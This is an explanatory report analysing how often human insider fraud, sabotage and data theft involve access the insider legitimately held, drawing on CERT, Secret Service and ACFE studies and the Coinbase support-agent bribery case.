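# How often insider incidents involve misuse of legitimately held access

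## What it means for an insider to misuse access they were entitled to

An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who has, or once had, authorized access to an organization's systems or data. Some insiders who defraud, steal from or sabotage an organization use accounts or systems they had no right to use, while others use access they were given for their work. The difference matters for defense because a system that checks only whether users have permission won't stop insiders from misusing the access they legitimately hold.

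*Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004), a joint report by the US Secret Service and the CERT computer security center at Carnegie Mellon University, describes two credit union employees whose normal work included altering credit reports when updated information came in. In the fall of 1996, they began taking money to remove negative indicators from particular credit histories and add fictitious positive ones. They continued for several months, and the fraud loss exceeded $215,000.

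Most systems guard their data with a permission check, which tests whether a user may perform a particular action on a particular resource. At the credit union, employees with editing rights were editing credit histories, so the check would have passed every time. It could not have distinguished an honest correction from one that someone had paid for, because it doesn't test the employee's purpose or the truth of the new entry. A system could test the entry's truth by comparing it with other evidence, such as the notice that was supposed to prompt the change, but that is a different kind of control. Stricter permissions would not have helped either, because the two employees needed to edit credit reports to do their jobs.

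These two used entitled access, meaning access that the organization had granted them for the resource in question and that was still in force when they used it. Similar crimes do not always involve entitled access. Marcus Betts, who worked for the credit reporting agency TransUnion, took bribes to falsify 654 credit histories, with losses of about a million dollars, according to the law firm Proskauer's summary of the 2007 appeal, *United States v. Betts*. His crime resembles the credit union case, but one would need to know whether his own job let him edit those files before counting the two together.

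### "Exceeded" and "misused"

*Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and colleagues, 2009) gives the definition of a malicious insider on which CERT's insider threat team based its research. It covers an organization's staff, contractors and business partners, past or present, whom the organization has at some point allowed to use its data or computer systems. They count as malicious insiders if they "intentionally exceeded or misused that access" and so damaged the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organization's information or systems.

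Insiders who "exceeded" their access went beyond what the organization granted, for instance by logging in as a coworker, while those who "misused" it used access they had been granted for a wrong purpose, as the credit report editors did.

Former employees belong with insiders who exceed their access, even if the computer still lets them in, because their right to use it ended with the job. Randazzo and colleagues describe a credit union that dismissed a system administrator and disabled his account, but forgot to remove his remote access through the firewall and did not change the root password, which gives full control of a machine. He got back in and made the system inaccessible for three days. A permission check using up-to-date records could have kept him out, but it would not have stopped the two employees who sold credit report edits, because their recorded permissions were already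 correct.

The definition joins the two verbs with "or", so a count of malicious insiders does not show how many cases involve each. The first half of the definition is even less informative. *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) states that every case in CERT's database meets the definition. The database therefore includes only insiders who have or had authorized access. The statement "all the insiders had authorized access" is true by definition, and would be true even if every one of them had broken in with a stolen password a year after leaving.

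An outsider who takes over an employee's account is not an insider in CERT's sense because they never had authorized access, even though the account gives them the same permissions as the employee.

Later definitions are broader. *Insider Threat Overview* (2017), from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT, covers anyone with past or present authorized access who might use it, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that harms the organization. The seventh edition of CERT's guide (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) extends this to workplace violence. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, refers to "authorized access or understanding" of an organization, so a person could qualify through knowledge alone. These definitions suit a company planning for every kind of risk, but the 2009 definition is more useful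 for the narrower question of how often people deliberately use their own access against an employer, because it requires intent and at least names misuse separately.

### Six access measures

To study entitled access, a researcher has to apply a further test to each case. This test, the study's access measure, determines whether the study calls an incident "authorized". At least six measures are possible, ranging roughly from loose to strict.

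| Access measure | Question about the insider | Who can pass it without using entitled access |
|---|---|---|
| Ever authorized | Did the organization ever grant this person access? | Someone who left years ago |
| Active account | Did the person have a live account at the time? | An employee who reached data that the account did not cover |
| Authorized for the data or function | Did the person's access cover the thing stolen or changed? | An employee who had such access but went in through a coworker's account |
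| Own username and password | Did the person log in under their own name? | A former employee whose login nobody closed |
| Ordinary user commands only | Did the person do it without special tools or programs? | Anyone sitting at a coworker's unlocked terminal |
| Normal duties | Was the act of a kind the person performed for the job? | Hardly anyone who still held the job |

The order is only approximate, because an incident can pass a strict measure without passing the looser ones above it. For example, someone can type ordinary commands into another person's account, or log in under their own name and then run a destructive program.

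The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) describes an incident that shows how far the measures can disagree. A subcontractor worked as a systems administrator for a government agency. The contracting firm offered the subcontractor a full-time job, withdrew the offer after a failed drug test and ended the employment on a Friday, but never told the agency. The subcontractor still had remote access to the agency's network. Over the weekend, the subcontractor logged in through an unauthorized account created earlier, disabled a server, changed passwords, deleted network printers and cleared the error logs. The agency's systems were down for 12 hours, which cost $60,000.

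This incident passes the "ever authorized" measure. It may well pass "active account" too, if the researcher counts the remote access that nobody had switched off. It arguably passes on ordinary commands, since administrators routinely change passwords and delete printers. It fails on "own username and password", and also on normal duties, because the subcontractor had none by Saturday. A study using a loose measure could therefore list the attack as authorized even though it involved no entitled access.

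The choice of measure can change a published result substantially. Randazzo and colleagues examined 23 banking and finance incidents and found that 78% involved authorized users with active accounts, but they could establish that the insider had used their own username and password in only 43%. Part of that gap is due to missing information, since the login details were known for only 18 of the incidents. Stricter measures generally have this problem because they require logs or an investigator's notes to establish whose password was used, whereas a newspaper report can be enough to show that someone once worked for a bank.

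Measures also vary by crime within a single publication. For theft of business information, Cappelli and colleagues report whether the insider had authorized access to the information taken. For sabotage, they report whether the insider used their own login, a coworker's, a shared account or a secret "backdoor" account set up beforehand. For fraud, they report logins and whether the insider used only legitimate user commands. Each measure suits its crime, but the resulting percentages may not be comparable across crimes.

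### The CERT case collection

Much of the evidence on insiders comes from one collection of incidents. The US Department of Defense established CERT in 1988, after the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program, disrupted the network that preceded the internet. In 2001 CERT, which had technical knowledge of networks, began working on insiders with the Secret Service, which had experience studying offenders' behavior.

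The first joint study covered incidents in US critical infrastructure, such as banking, government and telecommunications, between 1996 and 2002. Randazzo and colleagues report that the team found its cases in news and court databases and among the Secret Service's own computer fraud investigations. For each case, researchers read investigative reports, court records and press coverage, interviewed investigators and company representatives where they could, and answered several hundred questions about the insider and the incident. They worked backward from the harm to when the insider first had the idea.

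That study produced about 150 cases. CERT then carried on collecting:

- Cappelli and colleagues had approximately 250 by January 2009, of which they analyzed 190 in detail. The rest either lacked sufficient information or were still before the courts.
- Hanley and colleagues put the total at more than 550 in February 2011.
- The Software Engineering Institute reported over 1,600 in 2017, the year in which the team became the National Insider Threat Center. It listed court documents, interviews, media reports, social media and investigators' notes as its sources.
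- Gardner and colleagues reported over 3,000 in 2021.

Fraud has been the largest category for much of this time. The 2011 breakdown by Hanley and colleagues, which omits espionage, lists 168 cases of fraud, 120 of sabotage, 83 of intellectual property theft and 42 that fit none of these. By 2021, finance and insurance firms made up 28% of the victims whose industry CERT had recorded, and public administration another 20%. Because the use of entitled access differs sharply from crime to crime, a single rate for the whole collection would depend heavily on how many fraud cases CERT had collected.

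Sources differ on which incidents qualify for the CERT collection. Gardner and colleagues describe it as incidents in which the perpetrator was "charged and convicted or found liable" in a criminal or civil action. An earlier account, in The CERT Guide to Insider Threat's *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure*, is stricter, describing more than 700 cases in which a US court found the insider guilty. The 2019 slides from the Software Engineering Institute are looser, and say only that the incidents "by and large" led to legal action. The accounts may differ partly because some describe all the cases CERT holds and others only the cases it analyzes. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement*, for example, limits its statistics to incidents that were not dismissed or settled out of court, most of them from federal criminal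 courts.

On any of these versions, the typical case was detected and led to legal action. The advantage is that investigators, and often a court, have tested the facts, but incidents that employers dealt with privately are largely absent. Court records also do not always contain the details needed to measure access misuse. A prosecutor who has to show that a clerk sold customer files may have no reason to record which login the clerk used. Hanley and colleagues make a similar complaint about press reports, which often lack detail on how an insider carried out the attack.

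### Least privilege, separation of duties and revocation

Three long-standing controls on entitled access recur in this literature. Least privilege gives each user only the access the job requires. Separation of duties divides a sensitive operation so that no one person can complete it alone. Revocation withdraws access when a person leaves or changes jobs.

Least privilege and revocation both work by keeping the permissions that a system checks narrow and current. Gardner and colleagues give the example of salespeople who stole intellectual property after their employers had given them needless access to products under development. They also warn that organizations tend to give transferred employees the access needed for the new job without removing the access from the old one, so permissions pile up over a career. Prompt revocation would probably have stopped the dismissed credit union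 administrator. Neither control would have stopped the employees who sold credit report edits, because their access was current and no wider than their work required.

Separation of duties comes closer, because it adds a second person who can ask why a change is being made. Gardner and colleagues mention banks that require two officials to sign large cashier's checks, and they recommend building such rules into the technology, since employees easily get around a rule that exists only as policy. They argue that people are generally less likely to act maliciously if they need a colleague's cooperation. That is plausible, but two employees committed the credit union fraud together. If the credit union had required a second signature on every edit, the outcome would have depended on whether the second signer was the accomplice.

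## Three US sector studies of incidents from 1996 to 2002

The Secret Service and CERT sorted the 149 incidents from their first joint study by the victim's main industry and published reports on three sectors, all under the title *Insider Threat Study*. In 2004, Randazzo and colleagues covered 23 incidents in banking and finance, committed by 26 insiders. In 2008, Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore covered 52 incidents in information technology (IT) and telecommunications, and Kowalski, Conway and colleagues covered 36 in government. A 2005 report in the series, on 49 acts of sabotage, must overlap with these, since the four sets add up to 160 incidents, more than the 149 in the study.

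In the government sector, the researchers identified 53 reported cases and dropped 17, either because the culprit turned out not to be an insider or because they could not get information on the incident. For each remaining case, they asked, among other things, what access the insider had at the time and whether the insider had taken over someone else's account or connected remotely. For the 2008 reports, they also interviewed a few of the insiders, but used their statements only when other evidence corroborated them.

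Some questions still had no answer for some incidents. For the banking report, the researchers divided by all 23 incidents even when they had data on fewer, and gave the smaller base in a footnote. In the 2008 reports, they divided only by the cases with an answer. A banking percentage can therefore look lower than an IT or government one just because its base includes cases with no answer.

### Banking and finance

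Fraud accounted for 15 of the 23 banking incidents, theft of intellectual property for four and sabotage for four. Randazzo and colleagues give counts only for the two rows on logins below. The other counts are calculated from their percentages.

| What the insider had or did | Incidents | Share of all 23 | Share of incidents with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was an authorized user with an active account | 18 | 78% | – |
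| Used their own username and password | 10 | 43% | 56% (10 of 18) |
| Used someone else's account, an unattended terminal or social engineering (tricking someone into giving access) | 6 | 26% | 33% (6 of 18) |
| Used simple, legitimate user commands | 20 | 87% | – |
| Exploited, or tried to exploit, weaknesses in applications, business rules or procedures | 16 | 70% | – |

The figures of 78%, 56% and 43% measure different things. The 78% is the share of incidents in which the insider had a live account at the time, whether or not they used it. A teller with a live account who used a manager's unlocked terminal would count. The 56% is the share in which the insider used their own login, which was ten of the 18 incidents for which the researchers knew whose login was used. The 43% is the same ten incidents as a share of all 23. It is correct as the share in which the researchers could establish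 that the insider used their own login, but it treats the five unknown incidents as if the insider had got in some other way.

If all five of those insiders had used their own logins, the total would be 15 of 23, or 65%. The true share for these incidents is therefore between 43% and 65%, and 56% is a good estimate only if the unknown incidents resemble the known ones. They may differ, because incidents with poor password control may be more likely to end up among the unknowns. Randazzo and colleagues describe an organization whose default passwords were widely known to be the employees' office numbers, and others where several people openly shared a password. In such places nobody can be sure who used a login.

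In "10 of 18", the 18 are the incidents with login data, which may not be the same incidents as those involving the 18 insiders who had active accounts. Some of the ten may also have involved someone else's login, since an insider could use their own account for one step and a coworker's for another.

The 87% figure means that few of these insiders needed programming or hacking skills. It doesn't measure how many had authorized access, because anyone who gets into a system can use ordinary commands. One information systems specialist logged in on the evening of the day he lost his job, when he was no longer authorized to, and typed commands until the system shut down.

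The 70% figure is a better guide to what a permission check misses, because many of the weaknesses lay in how the business ran. One currency trader had written much of the software his employer used to record, confirm and audit trades, and had designed it to hide his illegal trades. His supervisor also ran the auditing department. When auditors raised concerns, they were told to stop, in case the trader became frustrated and quit. He could have hidden the trades even if every permission in the system had been up to date.

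A simpler case involved a manager of credit card accounts. He changed the address on an account he managed, had a new card and PIN sent to himself, withdrew cash and then changed the address back. He was entitled to work on that account, and was caught through audit logs. In another case, an employee of a company that supplied card terminals phoned a credit card company's help staff, posed as a distraught worker at a shop with a broken terminal, and got the information he needed to credit his own card. Both insiders committed card fraud with little technical skill, but only the account manager clearly used access he was entitled to.

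Randazzo and colleagues blur this distinction when they discuss detection, describing both simple commands and use of the insider's own account as characteristic of "most of the cases in this study". That is plainly true of simple commands, but it holds for the insider's own account only among the 18 incidents with data, and there by a single incident. *Secret Service and Cert Coordination Center Release Comprehensive Report Analyzing Insider Threats*, the U.S. Secret Service's publicity for the study, went further by giving the 87% and 78% figures in one sentence and omitting the own-password figure. A reader could easily conclude that about four in five insiders had logged in as themselves.

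### Information technology and telecommunications

The mix of IT incidents was very different. Of the 52 incidents, 24 involved only sabotage, 11 only theft of intellectual property and eight only fraud. Another six combined sabotage with theft, and three combined fraud with theft.

Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore found that only half of these insiders had authorized access to the systems or networks at the time. In 29% of cases the employer had disabled the insider's access, and in 23% the insider had left but the employer had failed to disable it. (The three figures add up to slightly more than 100%, so at least one case may fall into two groups.) Revoking access could have helped with the 23%, but it had not stopped the 29%, who found another way in.

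Many of them did so through other people's accounts. In 30% of cases the insider used another person's username and password, in 12% an unauthorized account they had created, and in 23% a shared account, such as one belonging to a group of system administrators. Over three-quarters of the insiders who used someone else's account were former employees. One, who had left a software team to work for a subsidiary, got into 16 of his old employer's computers through at least 24 accounts in his first month away.

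Insiders used their own username and password in 56% of cases, although only 50% had authorized access. The two percentages may be based on slightly different sets of cases, but the most likely explanation is that some former employees logged in to their own accounts, which nobody had closed. In banking, fewer insiders used their own username and password than had authorized access.

A few cases are hard to classify. One company's policy let a departing network administrator keep his email account, and after he left he used it to crash the email server. The company then asked him to help restore the server, and he used the opportunity to install a modem that let him back in later. He read executives' email and passed bid information to competitors. The company went out of business and put its damages at more than $7 million. The first attack arguably used access he was entitled to, but the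 later ones did not.

Entitlement is also unclear when an employer forgets to narrow someone's permissions. An employee in a telecommunications firm's payroll department moved to a job that no longer required privileged access to payroll accounts, but kept the access. She gave an associate confidential details of 1,500 colleagues, which he used for more than 100 identity thefts. A permission check would not have stopped her, but removing the access she no longer needed, as least privilege requires, would have. Her case is therefore a weaker example of unavoidable trust than that of the card account manager.

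### Government

Fraud was again the main crime in government, accounting for 21 of the 36 incidents. Most of it was embezzlement, but seven incidents involved false driver's licenses or other identity documents. Nine incidents were sabotage, three were theft of confidential information and three combined the two.

Kowalski, Conway and colleagues report that 85% of the insiders had authorized access when they committed their acts, including ordinary users (50% of the insiders), privileged users (24%) and system administrators (12%). Those percentages fit 17, eight and four people out of 34, or 29 in total, so the researchers apparently lacked this information for a few of the 38 insiders.

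Only 58% of insiders used just their own username and password throughout, and in 42% of incidents the insider used another account. If the percentages have roughly the same base, at least a quarter of the insiders had authorized access but used an account that wasn't theirs. One reason is that their own permissions were too narrow for what they wanted to do. For example, a customer service representative could cancel bills for legitimate reasons, within limits. When his supervisor went on extended sick leave, he obtained the supervisor's password and used it to alter bills for paying customers. The scheme caused losses of more than $3 million, though the agency recovered nearly all of the money. A study that recorded only whether insiders had authorized access would group him with the credit union employees who sold credit report edits, even though the permission limits on his own account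 had worked.

Others used someone else's account to avoid blame. A federal claims representative who had been banned from an online chat room took revenge by listing its administrator as dead in a government database. He used that database in his own job but made the entry from a coworker's computer.

The researchers attribute 69% of the insider activity to problems with access control, a broad category that includes excessive permissions, late revocation and the use of coworkers' accounts. In one case, a police communications officer who ran license checks for officers in the field began selling the information she looked up. She then noticed that she could also change the records, and helped create more than 195 false licenses over two years. Least privilege, which limits users to the access their jobs require, would have prevented the false licenses but not the sale of information, because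 she needed to read the records to do her job.

Half of the insiders exploited weaknesses in business processes. For example, a city employee who was responsible for entering vendors, purchase requisitions and inventory data defrauded the city of $264,000. He invented a vendor, ordered goods from it and adjusted the inventory to hide that nothing had arrived. His job gave him the access he needed for each step, though dividing these duties among several employees could have stopped him.

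### Whether access follows the crime

The table below compares the three sectors. Fraud and sabotage include incidents that also involved theft. The banking figure for insiders' use of their own passwords is based only on incidents with data, as in the later reports.

| | Banking and finance | Government | IT and telecommunications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 65% | 58% | 21% |
| Sabotage | 17% | 33% | 58% |
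| Authorized access or active account at the time | 78% | 85% | 50% |
| Own username and password | 56% | 58% (no other account) | 56% |
| Ordinary commands or other simple methods | 87% | 80% | 42% |
| Exploited weaknesses in applications or procedures | 70% | 50% (business processes) | 62% |

Rates of authorized access were high in banking and government, where fraud was the main crime, and much lower in IT, where sabotage was. Employment status probably explains the link between crime and access. Insiders who want revenge for losing a job have usually lost their access too, while those who sell false licenses have good reason to stay employed. Former employees or contractors made up 47% of the IT insiders, whereas 90% of the government insiders were current employees. Revenge was a motive for 56% of the IT insiders but for only about a quarter of those in banking and government.

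A rough calculation shows how much of the gap the mix of crimes could explain. If fraud has one rate of authorized access and all other crimes have another, and both rates are the same in every sector, the banking and IT figures imply rates of about 100% for fraud and 36% for everything else. Those rates predict 74% for the government mix, against the 85% that the researchers found. That is fairly close for such small numbers, but it doesn't prove that the mix explains the gap, because the sectors also differ in their systems and staff. Settling the question would take access figures for each crime. Cappelli and colleagues argued in the 2006 edition of CERT's guide that it had become important to analyze cases by type of malicious activity.

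The share of insiders who used their own passwords is nearly the same across sectors, but this may only be because the studies counted them differently. The government figure excludes anyone who also used another account, while the IT figure includes them. Since 21% of the IT cases involved more than one kind of account, the share who used only their own could be as low as 35%. The IT figure also includes former employees whose logins still worked.

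### How much 23 incidents can support

With so few incidents, chance alone could move the percentages a good deal. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed share, assuming that the cases are a random sample. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives the limits as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n the number of cases and z is 1.96. For 18 of 23, the interval runs from about 58% to 90%. The same method gives about 37% to 63% for IT and 70% to 94% for government, taking the counts as 26 of 52 and 29 of 34. Chance could easily account for the difference between banking and government, but not so easily for the one between government and IT.

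Even the range of 58% to 90% understates the uncertainty, because these 23 incidents are the ones that came to light, not a random sample. Randazzo and colleagues state that they "can say nothing about cases not known or reported".

The way cases were selected could make the figure too high or too low. Insiders who use their own accounts and ordinary commands are hard to detect, as the researchers point out, so the sample may include too few of them. But the Secret Service's computer fraud cases include unauthorized access with a password as a standard example, which would tend to bring in people without legitimate access. If only one bank incident in five became known, and half of the hidden ones involved an active account, the true figure would be about 56%, just below the interval. If all the hidden ones did, it would be about 96%, well above it.

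Collecting more cases in the same way would narrow the interval but still miss the incidents that banks never reported. CERT told Congress in 2011 that it had 147 cases from financial services, and the CERT Insider Threat Center drew on Secret Service files again for a 2012 study of fraud. If 78% of 147 cases involved active accounts, the interval would shrink to about 71% to 84%.

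## Fraud and the sale of customer data

The rough calculation from the early sector studies suggested that almost all fraudsters have authorized access when they commit the fraud. CERT's 2009 figure was lower. Cappelli and colleagues analyzed 77 US cases from 1996 to 2007 in which insiders stole or altered information for financial gain, and found that over 75% of them used authorized access.

Insider fraud cases include selling information as well as falsifying it. CERT had expected theft and fraud to form separate groups, but found that people who stole customer records to sell them had much in common with people who altered records for money. Both groups tended to hold low-level, non-technical jobs, such as data entry, that involved handling personal information. Employees who took information to a new job or a competing business formed a different group.

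### Access in the 77 cases

Cappelli and colleagues report that, besides having authorized access, 85% of these insiders logged in with their own username and password, compared with 56% in the earlier banking incidents with login data. Slightly over 10% compromised someone else's account. Two insiders used a computer that a coworker had left logged in, one used a customer's account, and one used a training account shared across the company.

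Almost all of the insiders used only legitimate user commands, and 16% of the crimes involved sophisticated technical methods. These figures can overlap because CERT counted compromising an account as a sophisticated method, alongside writing a program or creating a backdoor account. An insider who guessed a coworker's password and then typed ordinary commands could be counted in both.

Both authorized access and use of one's own login are needed to establish entitled access. The guide does not report how many insiders had both, but if 75% had authorized access and 85% used their own login, then between 60% and 75% did both, assuming the two percentages cover the same cases.

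Only five of the 77 insiders were former employees, and about a quarter, or roughly 19, lacked authorized access. Even if all five former employees were in that group, about 14 current staff must have gone beyond their own access. Revoking access promptly when employees leave would therefore have helped less here than in the IT and telecommunications incidents, where former employees were far more common.

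Some of those 14 probably logged in under their own names. More insiders used their own login than had authorized access, so about one in ten must have logged in as themselves and done something they had no authority to do. Former employees whose accounts were still open could explain only part of that group. For the rest, the most likely explanation is that the system allowed them to do more than their employer had approved.

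Fewer than 15% of the 77 had privileged access of any kind, and five had system or database administrator access. Only two made technical preparations. One disabled an automatic notice that told security staff whenever anyone used a certain highly restricted function, then used the function for his scheme. He could evidently get past the permission check, but he needed to stop the notice.

### The 2012 study of financial services

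CERT later studied fraud in financial services, again under the main title *Insider Threat Study*. Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012) drew 80 cases from Secret Service files, all from 2005 or later. Insiders committed 67 of these frauds, and outsiders acting without an insider's help committed the other 13, which the researchers included for comparison. All but one of the insider cases ended in a guilty verdict or plea. The researchers looked for frauds that involved information technology, so they left out many tellers who had just taken cash from a drawer.

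A case counted as "Authorized Use" if the person "performed business operations commensurate with their normal duties" and used no technical attack methods. This definition is close to "normal duties", the strictest of the access measures. The published count is looser than the definition because it also includes cases in which the person got around an authorized process by non-technical means.

| What the person relied on | Cases | Share of all 80 | Share of the 67 insider cases |
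|---|---|---|---|
| Previously authorized access | 52 | 65% | 78% at most |
| Non-technical bypass of an authorized process | 5 | 6% | 7% at most |
| Either of these | 57 | 71% | 85% at most |

The last column gives maximums because the researchers classified all 80 cases together, and outsiders may have committed some of the 57. The bypasses included bank insiders altering customers' statements to hide fraudulent transfers and then delivering the statements by hand.

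Even the 52 cases include some in which the person was no longer entitled to the access. According to the study's summary, it had been "authorized at an earlier time but subsequently withdrawn", for example because the person had changed jobs or employers. This seems inconsistent with the definition, since someone who has left a company no longer has normal duties there. One recently dismissed programmer used deception to get her remote access account reactivated, then used its privileges for sabotage. It is unclear whether the researchers counted her among the 52.

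But withdrawn access probably explains only a few of the 52. The frauds went undetected for almost 32 months on average, and few people could keep up such a scheme after losing the job that made it possible. If so, and if few of the 52 were outsiders, the share of insiders who used entitled access was not far below 78%. This is similar to the 2009 figure, although the 2009 cases came from many sectors and a different period.

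The insiders who committed fraud for longest were often those their employers trusted to check others. Of the 61 insiders whose role was known, 31 were managers, supervisors or bank officers. Managers' frauds lasted 33 months on average, compared with 18 for other staff. Their median damage was about $200,000, compared with $112,000. Accountants' frauds lasted even longer, at 41 months. Cummings and colleagues note that accountants were "often the first and last line of defense" for proper accounting procedures.

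*Spotlight on Insider Fraud in the Financial Services Industry* (Miller, 2021), a later CERT presentation, drew on more than 1,600 analyzed incidents of all kinds. It profiles fraudsters as current employees in non-technical positions who act on site, during normal working hours, over an average of 38 months. It lists "authorized access" as their method but gives no percentage. This larger set of incidents therefore supports the earlier picture of how insiders commit fraud, but it can't show whether the proportion is still around three-quarters.

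### Payroll and fake-vendor fraud

In a payroll fraud, the insider gets the employer to pay someone who does no work. Cappelli and colleagues describe a payroll manager who took more than $300,000 by repeating the same routine every week:

1. She added her husband to the payroll. Payroll staff have to be able to add new employees, so a permission check would pass.
2. She generated a paycheck for him, which is an ordinary payroll task.
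3. She immediately removed him from the payroll. Payroll staff also have to remove people who leave.

The third step hid the first two from anyone who checked the list of employees between paydays. The payments were still on record, however, and an accountant noticed the unauthorized checks about a year after the manager had left the company. If someone else had compared each week's payments with a separate staff list, the scheme might have failed in its first week.

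Cummings and colleagues describe a similar fraud by an accountant at an accounting firm. She had performed so well that her employer gave her sole responsibility for two clients, one of which was a staffing agency owned by her supervisor. She invented an employee for the agency and used the false identity to pay herself over six years. She also issued several fraudulent checks on the agency's behalf and deposited them in her own accounts. She stole more than $100,000 in total. The supervisor discovered the theft only while preparing to buy a house, when she found a large amount of cash missing from one of the agency's accounts.

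A fake-vendor fraud uses an invented supplier instead of an invented employee. The insider registers the supplier, or draws up a contract with a real organization that will provide nothing in return. The insider then submits an invoice, approves it or gets a colleague to approve it, and releases the payment, which the insider or a partner collects. In two of the 2012 cases, insiders paid outside parties, one of which posed as a vendor, and the outsiders promptly withdrew the money and shared it.

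A vice president of a federal credit union began by charging personal expenses to a corporate credit card and taking cash advances on it, which company policy forbade. To justify the advances, he created fake invoices on his work laptop and sent them to the relevant departments. He later wrote a fake contract with his wife's organization and wired the organization money for nonexistent services.

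Cummings and colleagues argue that when fake vendors appear in a payment system, the culprit is much more likely to be the administrator who pays vendors than a database administrator who has hacked in. Each document in such a scheme justifies the next step, so someone has to look outside the payment system to find out whether the supplier delivered anything.

Such frauds can last for years. Miller describes a manager who issued nearly 250 fraudulent refund checks, totaling nearly $50 million, to fake companies over almost 20 years. At least nine people helped without realizing it. When a new computer system with better controls became available, the manager persuaded the employer to keep the old one.

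### Missing and overridden controls

CERT's cases come mostly from prosecutions, whereas *Occupational Fraud 2026* also covers frauds that never reached a court. It is the latest edition of a worldwide survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. In mid-2025 the ACFE asked its members to describe the largest insider fraud they had investigated since January 2024. It received 10,276 responses, of which 2,402 were usable.

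Employers had referred only 54% of these cases to law enforcement, and 72% of the referrals led to a conviction. So about four in ten of the cases ended in the kind of conviction that CERT usually relies on. The survey has its own bias toward large frauds, because it asked each investigator for their largest case.

Billing schemes, which include the use of fake vendors, appeared in 21% of the cases and had a median loss of $90,000. Payroll schemes appeared in 10%, with a median loss of $63,000. Both typically lasted a little over a year.

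ACFE also asked which weakness in the employer's controls contributed most to the fraud. In 33% of cases, the employer lacked internal controls. In 19%, someone overrode existing controls, and in 18% there was too little management review.

These percentages describe why the employer failed to stop the fraud. They do not show whose account the insider used or what the insider had permission to do. The payroll manager who paid her husband used access that came with her job, and her case would probably count under missing controls or missing review. A clerk who stole a coworker's password because the company had no password rules might also count under missing controls, although the clerk had no right to use that account.

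Overrides are just as mixed. They include a director who abuses their own authority by telling staff to skip a second signature, and an employee who uses authority they don't have by borrowing a supervisor's password to get past a spending limit. The 19% is therefore not the share of fraudsters who broke in, nor is the remaining 81% the share who used access they were entitled to.

The survey makes it plausible that break-ins were uncommon. In about half of the cases, the main weakness was a lack of controls or of management review, so many of these insiders may have had few safeguards to bypass.

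### Selling customer records

An insider who sells data needs less access than one who commits payroll or vendor fraud, because permission to read a record is enough. The financial loss usually occurs elsewhere, when a buyer uses the record to impersonate the customer.

Cappelli and colleagues found a recurring pattern in which an outsider recruits an insider with a low-paid, non-technical job and access to personal information. The insider copies the information, and the outsider pays for it and uses it for fraud or identity theft. Insiders who stole information worked with outsiders in two-thirds of the cases, and an outsider had recruited them in half of the cases.

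The 2012 study found that frauds involving personal information lasted a median of six months, against 19 for other frauds, and caused median damage of about $52,000, against $186,000. Non-managers committed more than twice as many of these frauds as managers did. In Miller's figures, 54% of the frauds that targeted personal information (148 of 274) involved known collusion, compared with 22% of frauds with other targets.

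One manager who did take part ran a branch of a national bank. A man who had been in prison with the manager's father offered him $1,000 for each customer account. The manager refused at first, but his father persuaded him. Over three months he passed on the details of 25 people, some by phone from work and some on paper. The buyer made false identity documents and sent people into banks to withdraw a total of $228,000. Investigators identified the manager from the bank's logs of who had opened the customers' records, but only after customers had reported the thefts.

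A technical system is unlikely to stop someone from reading an account number aloud. One financial institution known to Cummings and colleagues was concerned enough about this to ban pencils, paper and printing among its helpdesk and customer service staff. Supervisors watched them at all times from a raised floor.

Criminals used the same method on a much larger scale at Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange. In *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), Coinbase reported that they had bribed a group of overseas support agents to steal customer data, then demanded $20 million from the company. Coinbase refused and offered a $20 million reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. In its filing with the US securities regulator, it said the agents had collected the information from internal systems "to which they had access in order to perform their job responsibilities".

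According to Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase Sued Over Bribed Workers' Disclosure of User Data* (2025), that access covered customers' names and contact details, images of their identity documents, account data, and parts of their bank account and Social Security numbers. The agents copied data on fewer than 1% of the exchange's monthly users, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Reimburses Customers Following $20 Million Extortion Attempt*. Coinbase still expected to spend between $180 million and $400 million on repairing the damage and reimbursing customers.

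The theft did not expose passwords or private keys, the secret codes that control a customer's cryptocurrency. Fortune (2025) reported that the data was not enough to break into Coinbase's vaults but helped criminals pose as Coinbase staff. They could then trick customers into sending the money themselves, which no limit on the agents' own accounts could prevent. In its notice, Coinbase advised customers to hang up on any caller who asked them to transfer funds.

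The agents almost certainly used access they legitimately held. Coinbase had given them the support systems for their work, but they had no business reason to open those particular records. Coinbase may not have been the only target. A person familiar with the incident told Fortune that the hackers had also approached other outsourcing companies, in some cases successfully.

### How the frauds came to light

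Security software rarely uncovered the frauds in CERT's cases. Network monitoring exposed only one of the 77 insiders in the 2009 analysis. Half were discovered because of irregular data, such as a suspicious bill or a wrong entry in someone's credit history. Five were caught because the stolen information appeared online or in an emailed offer to a competitor. System logs identified the insider in most cases, but usually only after someone had noticed that something was wrong.

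Cummings and colleagues similarly found that audits detected 41% of the frauds whose method of detection was known. Other non-technical means, such as customer complaints and coworkers' suspicions, accounted for 39%, and fraud-monitoring software for only 6%. Other employees often noticed the fraud, but none of them worked in IT. Because 45% of the 80 cases had no information on detection, the 41% represents only about 18 frauds.

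In ACFE's larger survey, tips were the most common means of detection, at 43% of cases, and more than half of them came from employees. Internal audit detected 15% and management review 13%. No other method, including automated monitoring, accounted for more than 5%. Audits appear less important here than in the 2012 study, but the difference may partly reflect how cases were labeled. Miller describes a bank manager who stole from some accounts to repay others and could not keep hiding it after going into the hospital. A customer raised a concern, and the bank then carried out an audit that exposed the fraud. A researcher could reasonably classify that case as detected by either a tip or an audit.

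A temporary bank employee in the 2012 study stole 12 bags of cash deposits, worth more than $92,000, and replaced them with fakes. All 12 customers complained that their deposits had not reached their accounts, but the bank did not investigate until the twelfth complaint.

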